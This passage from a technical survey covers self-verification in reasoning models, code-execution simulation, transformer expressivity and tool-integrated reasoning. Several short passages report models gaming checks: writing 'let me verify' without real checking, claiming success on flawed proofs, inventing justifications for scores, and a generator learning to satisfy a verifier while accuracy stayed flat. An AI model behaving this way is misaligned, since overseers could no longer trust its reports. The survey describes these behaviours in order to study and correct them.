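A checker that always fails does no damage in this scheme, because every attempt in the group gets the same reward and so has an advantage of zero. He and colleagues rely on this to handle occasional crashes in checkers written by a language model. They count a crash as 0, and DAPO skips any problem on which every attempt gets that score. A checker does harm when it is wrong about some answers and right about others, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and the checker's errors then cause some of those differences.

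## Whether reasoning models can check their own work

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model to produce answers that pass a verifier's checks. Judging whether an answer is right is a separate ability. A model that had it could do some of the verifier's work itself, by discarding wrong answers or continuing until it found a right one. Experiments from before RLVR suggested that language models were poor at judging their own answers.

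In 2024 Stechly and colleagues ran a loop like LLM-Modulo in which GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in a separate query. If it accepted the answer, the loop ended. Otherwise its critique and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt. The loop made results worse in almost every domain, and more rounds made them worse still. The main cause was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers, including almost every correct graph colouring. A loop that relies on its verdicts therefore sends correct colourings back for changes that may spoil them.

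Stechly and colleagues argue that a model which retrieves plausible text has no advantage at checking answers over finding them. Complexity theory might lead one to expect such an advantage, because finding a graph colouring is hard but checking one takes a single pass over the connections, but they reply that this applies to a system that runs the check. They also warn that multiple-choice tests exaggerate the benefit of self-critique. On a question with four options, a model that never repeats a rejected answer will be right within four tries, even if the critiques are useless.

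*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 showing that models rarely fixed their own reasoning errors without outside feedback.

### Training only to solve, or only to judge

After RLVR, models began to write things like "let me check this" in their reasoning without any training to do so. Chen and colleagues tested whether learning to solve had also taught them to judge. They took three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and trained two versions of each with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One version earned its reward only for solving mathematics problems. The other earned it only for judging solutions, as follows:

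1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program labels each solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with the key.
2. The program discards malformed and overlong solutions, along with every problem that the model never solved.
3. From the rest it picks 128 solutions to a variety of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model judges these solutions and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label.

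Both versions then judged solutions written by a different model and solved problems from six benchmarks. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives the average length of a solution.

| Model | Judging: untrained / solver / judge | Solving: solver / judge | Tokens: solver / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 / 46.0 / 62.3 | 20.2 / 21.7 | 1,604 / 1,227 |
| 3B | 59.8 / 55.2 / 65.7 | 28.5 / 29.5 | 3,273 / 1,936 |
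| 7B | 64.5 / 68.8 / 69.5 | 38.9 / 38.4 | 4,458 / 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model better at judging. Their two smaller models support this, since the 1.5B solver hardly improved as a judge and the 3B solver got worse. The 7B model fits less well, because its solver version gained 4.4 points as a judge, almost as much as the version trained only to judge. The judge version's lead over the solver version shrinks from 16.4 points to 10.5 and then to 0.7 as the models grow, but three models are too few to say whether that is a trend.

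The models trained only to judge answers were about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. Chen and colleagues think these models recognise sooner when a line of reasoning has gone wrong and so write less of it. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that training on judging is partly training on solving, because the most direct way to judge an answer without the key is to work out the problem and compare.

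Alternating between training to solve and training to judge produced better solvers than training only to solve. It raised average solving accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7% for the 1.5B model, from 28.5% to 29.4% for the 3B model and from 38.9% to 40.3% for the 7B model. But for the 3B model, training only to judge did as well.

### Checking steps that check nothing

A reasoning model may write "let me verify" without the check having any effect on its answer. Chen and colleagues call this fake verification, and cite a 2025 analysis which found that it makes up most of the checking in reasoning traces. Yu and colleagues measured the broader problem of written reasoning that plays little part in reaching a model's answer.

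*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model checking its own answer and missing the error. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A 7B model trained only on solving answered 222, then correctly verified that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6, which is divisible by 3. Those checks only show that 222 is a multiple of 6, and a multiple of 30 must also end in 0. The same base model, trained on both solving and judging, answered 2,220 and checked the final zero as well as the digit sum.

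The two checks are worded almost identically, so counting phrases like "let me verify" can't separate real checks from fake ones. Liu and colleagues counted such words and found that responses containing them were more often correct after joint training, by 1.7 to 6.5 points depending on the model. But a model may check more often on some kinds of problem than on others, which would also change the accuracy of these responses.

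Chen and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the reasoning itself. They collected a 7B model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 cut it short and insert mistakes, and asked each model to continue from the altered text. A model whose checks have no effect will carry the mistake through to its answer. The model that had learned to judge recovered much more often than the untrained model. The model that had learned only to solve recovered little more often than the untrained one, even though at 7B the two trained models were almost equal at judging finished solutions. So judging a finished solution and noticing a mistake partway through one's own reasoning seem to be partly different skills.

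### Training both abilities at once

RISE, a method by Liu and colleagues, trains a model to solve problems and judge solutions in the same PPO update. The model attempts a batch of 1,024 problems, and a program scores each solution 1 if the answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it is not in the required format. The program then turns some of these solutions into new prompts, which describe the scoring rules and ask the model to predict the score. An exact prediction earns the full reward.

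RISE barely changed how well the models solved problems, compared with training on solving alone. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 24.4% for the 1.5B model and from 41.7% to 42.9% for the 7B model. Judging seemed to improve much more, from 26.8% to 74.5% for the 1.5B model, from 35.8% to 74.3% for the 3B model and from 46.6% to 69.2% for the 7B model.

Each model judged its own solutions, most of which were wrong, so these judging scores need a baseline. The table gives the 7B results, and its last column shows the score of a judge that rejects every RISE solution, assuming that the wrong answers were all in the required format.

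| Benchmark | Solver-only: solved / judged correctly | RISE: solved / judged correctly | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.5 / 75.9 | 74.8 / 83.8 | 25.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.3 / 56.5 | 55.9 / 72.5 | 44.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7 / 41.6 | 36.7 / 65.9 | 63.3 |
| Minerva | 34.2 / 37.3 | 34.6 / 48.6 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 12.5 / 75.0 | 87.5 |

A model that accepts everything it writes will judge correctly as often as it solves correctly. The solver-only model's judging accuracy is close to its solving accuracy on every benchmark, so it was probably approving nearly all its own answers. GPT-4 had the opposite fault with graph colourings, which it nearly always rejected.

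RISE corrected the bias towards acceptance. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the trained model's judgments score clearly higher than accepting everything or rejecting everything would, so the model can tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. On AIME 2024 and Minerva, rejecting everything would have scored higher, and on OlympiadBench it would have scored almost the same. The largest improvement in the table, on AIME 2024, could therefore come from learning that answers to hard problems are usually wrong, which a model can apply without checking a solution.

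Liu and colleagues also trained a version on a fixed set of solutions collected in advance from the finished solver-only model. It solved problems as well as RISE but judged its own answers much less accurately. A verifier apparently has to be trained on the generator's current mistakes, even when both are the same model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, used GRPO to train a model to solve problems and judge solutions together, with a reward that discourages giving the same verdict every time. Suppose six of eight attempts at a problem are correct. If each right verdict got a reward of 1, always accepting would average 0.75. Zhang and colleagues instead give 2 × (wrong attempts)/8 for accepting a correct solution and 2 × (correct attempts)/8 for rejecting a wrong one, which here is 0.5 and 1.5. Always accepting then averages (6/8) × 0.5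 = 0.375, and always rejecting averages (2/8) × 1.5 = 0.375. Judging every solution correctly averages 0.75, so the model gets the highest reward by distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues' 7B model judged its own MATH500 solutions with 87.2% accuracy, against 73.2% for the untrained model. It had solved 83.6% of the problems, so judging every solution correct would have scored about 84%. On AIME 2024, a 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 56.7%, but it solved 43.0% of the problems, so judging every solution wrong would have scored about 57%. They didn't test a model trained only on solving as a judge, so these figures can't separate the effects of training on judging and training on solving.

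They have better evidence that the verdicts are useful. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and weighted each solution's vote by 1 + αs, where s is the probability the model gives to "yes, this is correct" and α sets how much the verdicts matter. With α = 1, three solutions with the answer 12 and s = 0.2 have a total weight of 3.6, while two with the answer 15 and s = 0.9 have 3.8, so 15 wins. Compared with a plain majority vote, the weighted vote raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 52.0% to 57.7% on AIME 2024 and from 91.0% to 93.6% on MATH500. It raised the 7B model's accuracy from 86.0% to 87.2% on MATH500 but lowered it from 21.7% to 19.0% on AIME 2025.

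*From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. Ordinary GRPO, which rewards only solving, raised a 3B model's judging accuracy from 16.2% to 32.9%. GRPO-Verif, which adds a judging term to the objective, raised it to 37.1% and left solving accuracy unchanged at about 38%.

The starting point probably explains most of the difference. Wang and colleagues began with a base model that had no instruction tuning. It solved 28.1% of the problems, so accepting all its answers would have scored about 28% and rejecting them all about 72%. Its judging accuracy of 16.2% was below both, which suggests that it often failed to give a readable verdict, and GRPO may mainly have taught it to answer in the required form. Even after GRPO, the model's judging accuracy was below its solving accuracy. The further gain from GRPO-Verif came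 almost entirely from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, where the model gave six more correct verdicts than with GRPO.

### Learning from a verifier that has seen the solution

An answer key can teach a model to say "wrong", but it can't teach the model to find the mistake, such as a missed boundary case or a theorem applied outside its conditions. Wu and Raghunathan noticed that the same model finds mistakes more easily with a correct solution in front of it, because it only has to compare the two. Their method, self-trained verification, uses that advantage as a source of training data:

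1. The generator attempts a problem.
2. A copy of the verifier, the teacher, reads the attempt together with the reference solution. It gives a probability to each possible next token of a verdict and critique.
3. The student verifier, which has the same starting weights, reads only the problem and the attempt, and writes its own verdict and critique.
4. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's on the text that the student wrote. An extra reward for correct verdicts comes from the answer key.

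The finished verifier works without a reference solution. Teacher and student are the same network with different prompts, so the method distills extra information rather than greater ability.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the trained verifier with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on two sets of about 150 mathematics problems each. The untrained model had solved each problem in the Hard set in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, and had never solved any in the Hardest set. The generator and verifier took turns for up to 20 rounds. With the trained verifier, the generator solved 27.4% of the Hard set and 5.5% of the Hardest. With the untrained verifier, it solved 20.6% of the Hard set. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, solved 17.8% and 2.7% in one attempt without a verifier. Training the verifier only on whether its verdicts were correct helped very little. Training it to imitate samples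 of the teacher's text didn't help at all, which Wu and Raghunathan attribute to the verifier's own phrasings appearing only in use and not in training.

A loop of this kind can fail unnoticed. An untrained verifier's scores kept rising each round while accuracy stayed flat, because the generator was learning from the feedback how to satisfy the verifier. After training, the verifier accepted three to five times as many correct answers for the same total number of acceptances.

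The verifier's critiques helped independently of its verdicts. Wu and Raghunathan tested this by supplying perfect verdicts from the answer key and varying only the critique. Compared with a generic message that the answer seemed incorrect, critiques from the untrained model added 5.2 points on the Hard set, and critiques from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

They also let a generator judge its own answers after ordinary RLVR had stopped improving it. It verified only slightly better than the untrained model, so training this 8B model to solve hard problems did little to improve its ability to judge answers to them.

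### Taking the verifier away again

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator in a loop with the verifier, starting from the model that RLVR could no longer improve. Each training episode ran through several rounds of attempt, critique and revision. The verifier's weights stayed fixed, and the reward depended only on whether the last answer matched the key, so a bad critique could waste a round but couldn't earn a reward for a wrong answer.

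This design doesn't directly reward a good first attempt, because the generator can always rely on the critique to fix its mistakes. Still, first-attempt accuracy without any verifier rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest set and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard set. Using the same extra computation for ordinary RLVR brought no gain.

An ablation tested how much of the improvement came from the trained verifier. The table gives accuracy averaged over both sets, in percent.

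| Training of the generator | First try | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR until it stops improving | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Then RLVR that starts from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Then the loop, with the generator as its own verifier | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Then the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The trained verifier raised the generator's first-try accuracy by 7.5 points, but the generator gained 6.1 of those points by critiquing itself during training, without a reference solution. Most of the gain therefore can't be knowledge transferred from the verifier. It more likely comes from practice at revising, because several rounds give the generator more chances to solve a hard problem, and GRPO gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails.

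The loop still adds 12.1 points to the final generator's first-try score, so the component gap hasn't closed. A first-try score also can't show whether the generator now notices mistakes while it reasons or starts with better approaches.

### A proof verifier at large scale

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion weights and judge short answers that a program can label. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model to judge written proofs, which have no answer key. They report that RLVR on final answers had not taught models to judge proofs. Such models often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where a separate verifier easily found errors.

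The researchers began with 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier wrote an analysis and a score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the reasons. So they trained a meta-verifier, also on expert ratings, to check whether the flaws described in an analysis really existed, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without loss of accuracy in the scores.

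The proof generator then learned to write a proof followed by an honest assessment of it. Its reward is

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score) · (quality of its analysis)

provided that the response has the right format. With a perfect analysis, a few cases come out as follows:

| The proof | The model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
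| Minor gaps (0.5) | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | 1 | 0 |

Under plain RLVR, a model that fails gets the same reward whether or not it reports the failure. Here, reporting a failure earns 0.24, and finding and fixing the flaw before finishing earns more.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier confirm the flaws it reported. A proof with no confirmed flaws got the label 1, and a proof with enough confirmed flaws got the lower score. The program discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely.

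In the competition tests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. It wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and for the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

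This is the strongest evidence that a network can take over a verifier's judging in a field without exact checks, though the competitions contain only 24 problems. In another experiment, the model's own scores picked out its better proofs, but the grader was the same verifier the generator had learned from. The team also didn't report how a model trained only on final answers would do with the same 64 checks per proof, so the competition results don't isolate the effect of training on verification. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar reward for their 8B verifier, with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, and saw little effect. Their test isn't a replication, because they had neither the original meta-verifier nor a model of comparable size.

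### Grading proofs against experts

Independent benchmarks compare models' grades with those of mathematicians. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected expert grades from 0 to 7 for 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. They then had graders choose the best of 16 proofs. A simple right-or-wrong judge chose proofs with an average expert grade of 2.48, compared with 4.14 for their grader, ProofGrader, and 4.62 for human experts. The candidate proofs were the same, so ProofGrader's 1.66-point gain over the simple judge came from more careful grading.

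In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models grade solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that even the best left "considerable room for improvement". Their new grading method beat ProofGrader by 26.4% on a measure of agreement with experts that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares seven judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on university-level proofs and treats reliable grading at that level as unsolved.

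These benchmarks measure how well a model judges proofs in general, not how well it judges its own. A model may have more trouble detecting its own errors, because the misconception that caused an error can also affect the check.

### From small models to large ones

A model that usually solves a problem can judge someone else's final answer by solving the problem again and comparing, though being a good solver helps less with judging proofs. Models get better at this kind of judging as they get better at solving, which could be why the 7B solver almost caught up with the 7B judge. The finding that solving doesn't teach judging is therefore the least likely of the small-model results to hold for larger models on short-answer problems they can mostly solve. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, and only models with up to 7 billion weights.

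Solving the problem again helps much less when checking a proof, because two correct proofs of a theorem may have nothing in common. A judge has to examine the steps it was given. In the large models that Shao and colleagues describe, the gap between solving and judging proofs persisted, and narrowing it required expert labels and a dedicated reward. Training on judging itself helped both Chen and colleagues' 1.5B model and the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2, although the methods differ too much to compare the size of the effect.

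Researchers know how checking works inside a network only from Lee and colleagues' study of a small CountDown model, which had the easy task of comparing its result with a target number stated in the problem. Competition problems don't state their answers, and proofs have no target number, so a network must check them some other way. The damaged-reasoning test shows that training can make a model better at checking such work, but it doesn't show which parts of the network do the checking.

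## Training a model to simulate the interpreter

A test suite checks a program by running it on an interpreter, which executes the program line by line and tracks every variable. A network that could predict all those values could determine what a program does without running it. This is the most literal way to simulate a verifier, because the network has to reproduce the intermediate steps as well as the result. The task was easier for MuZero's learned simulator, which only had to predict what mattered for MuZero's own play.

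The training signal is also much richer than in RLVR, where a verdict carries at most one bit about thousands of tokens. A recorded run shows the correct value of every variable after every line, so each token of the prediction has its own target. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring et al., 2026) traces the idea of training a model to simulate the interpreter back to 2014, when researchers designed special networks for it.

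### Code World Model

In September 2025 Meta released Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights. According to *CWM* (2025), Meta trained it on execution traces, which are records of real program runs, between general pretraining and fine-tuning. Take a function that adds up the squares of the numbers in a list. For the list [2, 3], the trace looks roughly like this:

| Line that runs | What changes |
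|---|---|
| total = 0 | total is 0 |
| for n in numbers | n is 2 |
| total = total + n * n | total is 4 |
| for n in numbers | n is 3 |
| total = total + n * n | total is 13 |
| for n in numbers | nothing; the loop ends |
| return total | the function returns 13 |

The model receives the source code and the input and has to produce the order in which the lines run and the resulting values. Meta traced more than 120 million functions, along with programming competition solutions and the unit tests of over 21,000 software repositories. A second language model rewrote 75 million traces as plain descriptions, and Meta discarded any that ended in the wrong output. The traces leave out global variables and any effects outside the program.

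CruxEval tests this ability with 800 short Python functions. The model gets a function and an input and must predict the output. The table gives the percentage the model got right before and after the last training stage, which was RLVR on programming, mathematics and bug-fixing tasks.

| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 67.8 | 66.6 |
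| Output only, in trace format | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Full trace, then output | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Written reasoning, then output | 83.3 | 94.3 |

A real interpreter would score 100%, so the component gap is the model's error rate, which is 33.4 points when it answers at once and 5.7 when it reasons first. Reinforcement learning barely changed the accuracy of traces but raised the accuracy of written reasoning by 11 points. Meta sampled the two versions' answers differently, so small differences mean little. Reasoning also used more tokens, at 1,164 per answer against 497 for a trace.

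Learning to simulate programs didn't make models better at fixing them. In a trial with smaller, 8-billion-weight models, adding traces to the training data raised output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

Meta also tested whether Code World Model could predict if a program ever stops. Running the program can't always answer this, because a program that is still running might stop later. On 230 small programs, half of which never stop, the model was right 37% of the time when it answered directly and 94% of the time when it reasoned first. But Qwen3-32B also scored 94% with reasoning, so this test doesn't show that training on traces helped.

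### Errors on strings

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where the simulated runs go wrong. On CruxEval, 73% of the wrong answers were strings, although strings made up only 46% of the correct outputs. To test whether data type was the cause, Rahmani built programs that apply several simple functions in a row, without loops or branches, and varied only what the functions worked on.

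The model got every five-step program right for numbers, lists, sets, dictionaries, single characters, bits and Booleans. There were only ten programs of each kind, and 70 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. For strings, accuracy fell from 75% on two-step programs to 25% on five-step programs, with 100 programs at each length.

Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. A language model receives text as tokens, not individual characters, and the same characters can form different tokens in different contexts. One CruxEval function splits the text "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs, which should give "a", an empty string and "b". The model answered "a", "-" and "b". On its own, "-." is a single token, but that token never appears in "a-.-.b" because the tokenizer groups the characters differently. Numbers and lists keep a more stable form from one step to the next.

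Rahmani rewrote the failed programs so that intermediate values appeared as separate variables, which raised the CruxEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%, but the string programs gained only 3 to 5 points. The scores could not go down because only failed programs were rewritten.

### How errors compound

Before the test, Rahmani tried the model on 25 string functions one at a time and kept the 15 it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's average accuracy on those 15 was 95.3%. If each step were independently correct with that probability, the model would get a d-step program right with probability 0.953ᵈ.

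| Steps | Expected if steps are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

The 95.3% is probably a little too high, because Rahmani tested each function only ten times and kept the ones that did well. That can't explain the difference, since even 90% per step would leave 59% after five steps.

The steps are therefore not independent. The calculation already counts one wrong step as a failure, so the extra loss must come from steps that are harder in a chain than on their own. Each operation produces a longer or stranger string with different token boundaries, which makes the next operation more likely to fail. The observed column implies that the fifth step succeeds in only about 64% (25/39) of the programs that were right after four, although each row uses different random programs.

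Meta's figures suggest that errors can also spread after the first mistake. Code World Model predicted 96.9% of the individual states in CruxEval traces exactly. A trace has about 20 steps, so if errors were independent, only about half of the traces would have none. But the final output was right in 88% of cases. The most likely explanation is that most traces contain no errors, and in the rest one mistake causes errors in the states that follow.

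### Long runs

To test long runs without the complication of strings, Rahmani used programs that shuffle five variables up to 128 times. Each line assigns new values to all five at once, for example "a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d". The model writes out the values after every line, so at each step it needs only the previous values and the next command.

Accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 steps. In most failures, the model applied the commands correctly but miscopied one from the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, so that the model only had to work out the values, accuracy at 128 steps was 90%.

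So the model had taken over updating the variables from the interpreter, but not tracking which line comes next. A counter in ordinary code could do that with almost no compute. Even with this help, the simulation isn't exact. 90% accuracy over 128 steps corresponds to about 99.92% per step, or one error in 1,200 steps. At that rate, 44% of 1,000-step runs would be right, and 0.03% of 10,000-step runs.

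### The cost in tokens

The number of tokens needed to simulate a run grows in proportion to the number of steps. In Meta's CruxEval traces, a step takes about 23 tokens, 11.7 for the state and 11.2 for the line of code. Code World Model can process about 131,000 tokens at once, enough for about 5,700 steps. A function that compares every pair of items in a list of 100 executes about 9,900 lines, so its trace wouldn't fit. Python does the same work in a few thousandths of a second, and a model that calls Python writes the program only once, however long it runs.

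Large variables also lengthen the trace, because it includes a variable's new value every time the variable changes. In Rahmani's tests, 4.1% of the runs on HumanEval, another set of short programs, hit the 8,000-token limit before they finished.

One remedy is to skip steps. Beck and colleagues fine-tuned Code World Model to respond to debugger commands, which let programmers pause a program at a chosen line and inspect its variables. The fine-tuned model could jump straight to the end of a CruxEval function and give the returned value with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the original model. Accuracy was 83.2% when the prompt also contained the line with the return statement. Jumps that skipped more steps were less accurate. The model predicted lines reliably, and most of its errors were in the values of variables.

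The fine-tuned model could also work backwards from a function's output to an input that produces it, which an ordinary interpreter can't do. It succeeded in 66.5% of cases.

### What one pass can compute

How much a model can skip depends partly on what it can compute without writing anything down. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text gather information from earlier positions at the same time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) therefore compares a transformer with a circuit whose depth does not grow with the length of its input.

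A transformer of fixed depth that computes with limited numerical precision and writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input and some gates can report whether most of their inputs are 1. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the transformer's width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the input for it to solve problems outside TC⁰.

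TC⁰ includes some problems that seem to require going through the input one bit at a time, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) proves that a transformer with two layers can do this in one pass and that one layer is not enough. It also gives a four-layer construction that avoids several unrealistic assumptions of earlier ones.

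Tracking shuffles of five items is probably outside TC⁰. The formal version of Rahmani's test, the word problem for the group S₅, gives a list of permutations of five items and asks whether applying them all in order returns every item to its original place. This problem is as hard as any in the class NC¹, which complexity theorists believe is larger than TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) extends this conditional result to a simpler-looking task, following a chain of links to its end.

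The obstacle is the network's depth. A network can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for 128 permutations and 20 for a million. Any fixed number of layers is therefore too few for a long enough sequence. The result doesn't rule out any particular length, and 7 rounds might well fit into a network with dozens of layers. It also can't explain why Code World Model failed at 128 steps, since that model wrote down every state.

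### What written steps add

Once a transformer writes intermediate steps and reads them back, the limit on depth no longer applies, because each new token gets a full pass through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that such a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing a number of steps proportional to the number the machine takes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that the transformer still stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

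The converse bound limits how far a model can shorten its working. A Turing machine can use roughly t² steps to simulate a transformer that writes t tokens. A problem that takes a Turing machine at least a trillion steps therefore needs about a million written tokens, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that longer working always adds power. For any reasonable budget of r(n) steps on inputs of length n, with r(n) at least n, and any ε > 0,

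CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)¹⁺ᵋ)

where CoT(r(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with a number of written steps proportional to r(n). Some problems are thus solvable with n¹·⁰¹ steps but not with n.

The proof first combines the simulations in both directions with the classical theorem that a Turing machine can solve more problems when given more time. This shows that some problems can be solved in t⁹ written steps but not in t. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding the input with blank symbols, so that the same number of steps is small relative to the input's length. If the same problems could be solved in n and n¹⁺ᵋ steps, padding would show that this also holds for n¹⁺ᵋ and n¹⁺²ᵋ, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the first result.

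These theorems concern what some setting of the weights can do, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find it. But what a transformer can compute is related to what it can learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound on how well a transformer can learn to tell even from odd numbers of 1s if it writes intermediate steps, and a much less favourable one if it doesn't.

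### Programs compiled into weights

Engineers can also set the weights by calculation instead of training. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language designed around the operations of a transformer. One example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled network's one feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise. Its one attention head then averages the marks up to each position. For the input x, a, x, x, the result is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4.

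*ALTA* (2024), by Shaw, Cohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, goes further with a language that allows loops. One of its programs computes whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. Each position combines its own bit with its left neighbour's answer to get the answer for all the bits so far. The program uses the same weights in every layer and needs N − 1 layers for an input of N bits, so the network's depth grows with the input.

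Shaw and colleagues use such programs to find out why training fails. They know that a correct setting of the weights exists, so they can train the same kind of network on the compiled program's intermediate states and see whether training reaches a correct setting. Sometimes this was enough for the network to learn the algorithm. In other cases training failed because of how the network represented positions in the text. They also prove that if the training examples never use some part of a program, some of the compiled network's weights could change without affecting any answer in training. Training on those examples can't determine these weights, even with every intermediate state supplied.

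More recent work compiles whole computers into transformers. According to *Loom* (2026), Tzamos built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run, into a transformer with only seven layers. Saldyt and Kambhampati added memory, registers and compiled algorithms to Llama 3.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, built exact arithmetic into two existing language models without training. Standard models rescale all their internal signals from layer to layer by a factor that varies with the text, which would corrupt a calculation. Sah's circuit therefore carries a reference value r next to each number x. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor λ, so their ratio is still x/r. The circuit occupies extra channels added to each layer and uses less than 0.06% of the weights.

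On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the two models scored 99.17% and 100%. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples gave 42.2% and 61.7%. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, so the comparison doesn't show that training can't succeed. Addition, subtraction and multiplication are also within TC⁰, so theory doesn't rule out learning them. The work is a single-author preprint, and the circuit leaves out division and limits the size of products.

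Other comparisons had similar results. *Spec2Weights* (2026) reports that Lehmann had language models compile the rules of games into small networks, which did far better than networks of the same design trained from scratch. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the weights of small game-playing networks. OpenAI's Astra wrote a network for Breakout whose first layer computes where the ball will land and whose second layer moves the paddle there. But every model scored higher when it wrote its strategy as ordinary code.

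The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) finds that compilers of this kind can still handle only small programs and few types of operation. They also need someone to supply the algorithm, so the exactness comes from the program and not from what the network learned from a verifier's feedback. Tzamos's interpreter is exact, but it still writes out its run as a growing trace, so a long program takes many tokens too.

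## Training with tools: why the checker stays outside

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model writes code, runs it in a real interpreter and continues from the output instead of simulating the program itself. Reinforcement learning can train this too, using the same method as RLVR except that the interpreter supplies part of the text in each attempt.

### ReTool and ToRL

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions in which code and its output replaced the hand calculations. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each attempt at a mathematics problem went like this:

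1. The model reasons in text until it has written a block of Python code and a marker that closes the block.
2. The training program pauses the model and runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which faulty code can do no damage.
3. The training program adds the sandbox's output, or its error message, to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text, with either more code or a final answer.
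5. A rule compares the final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

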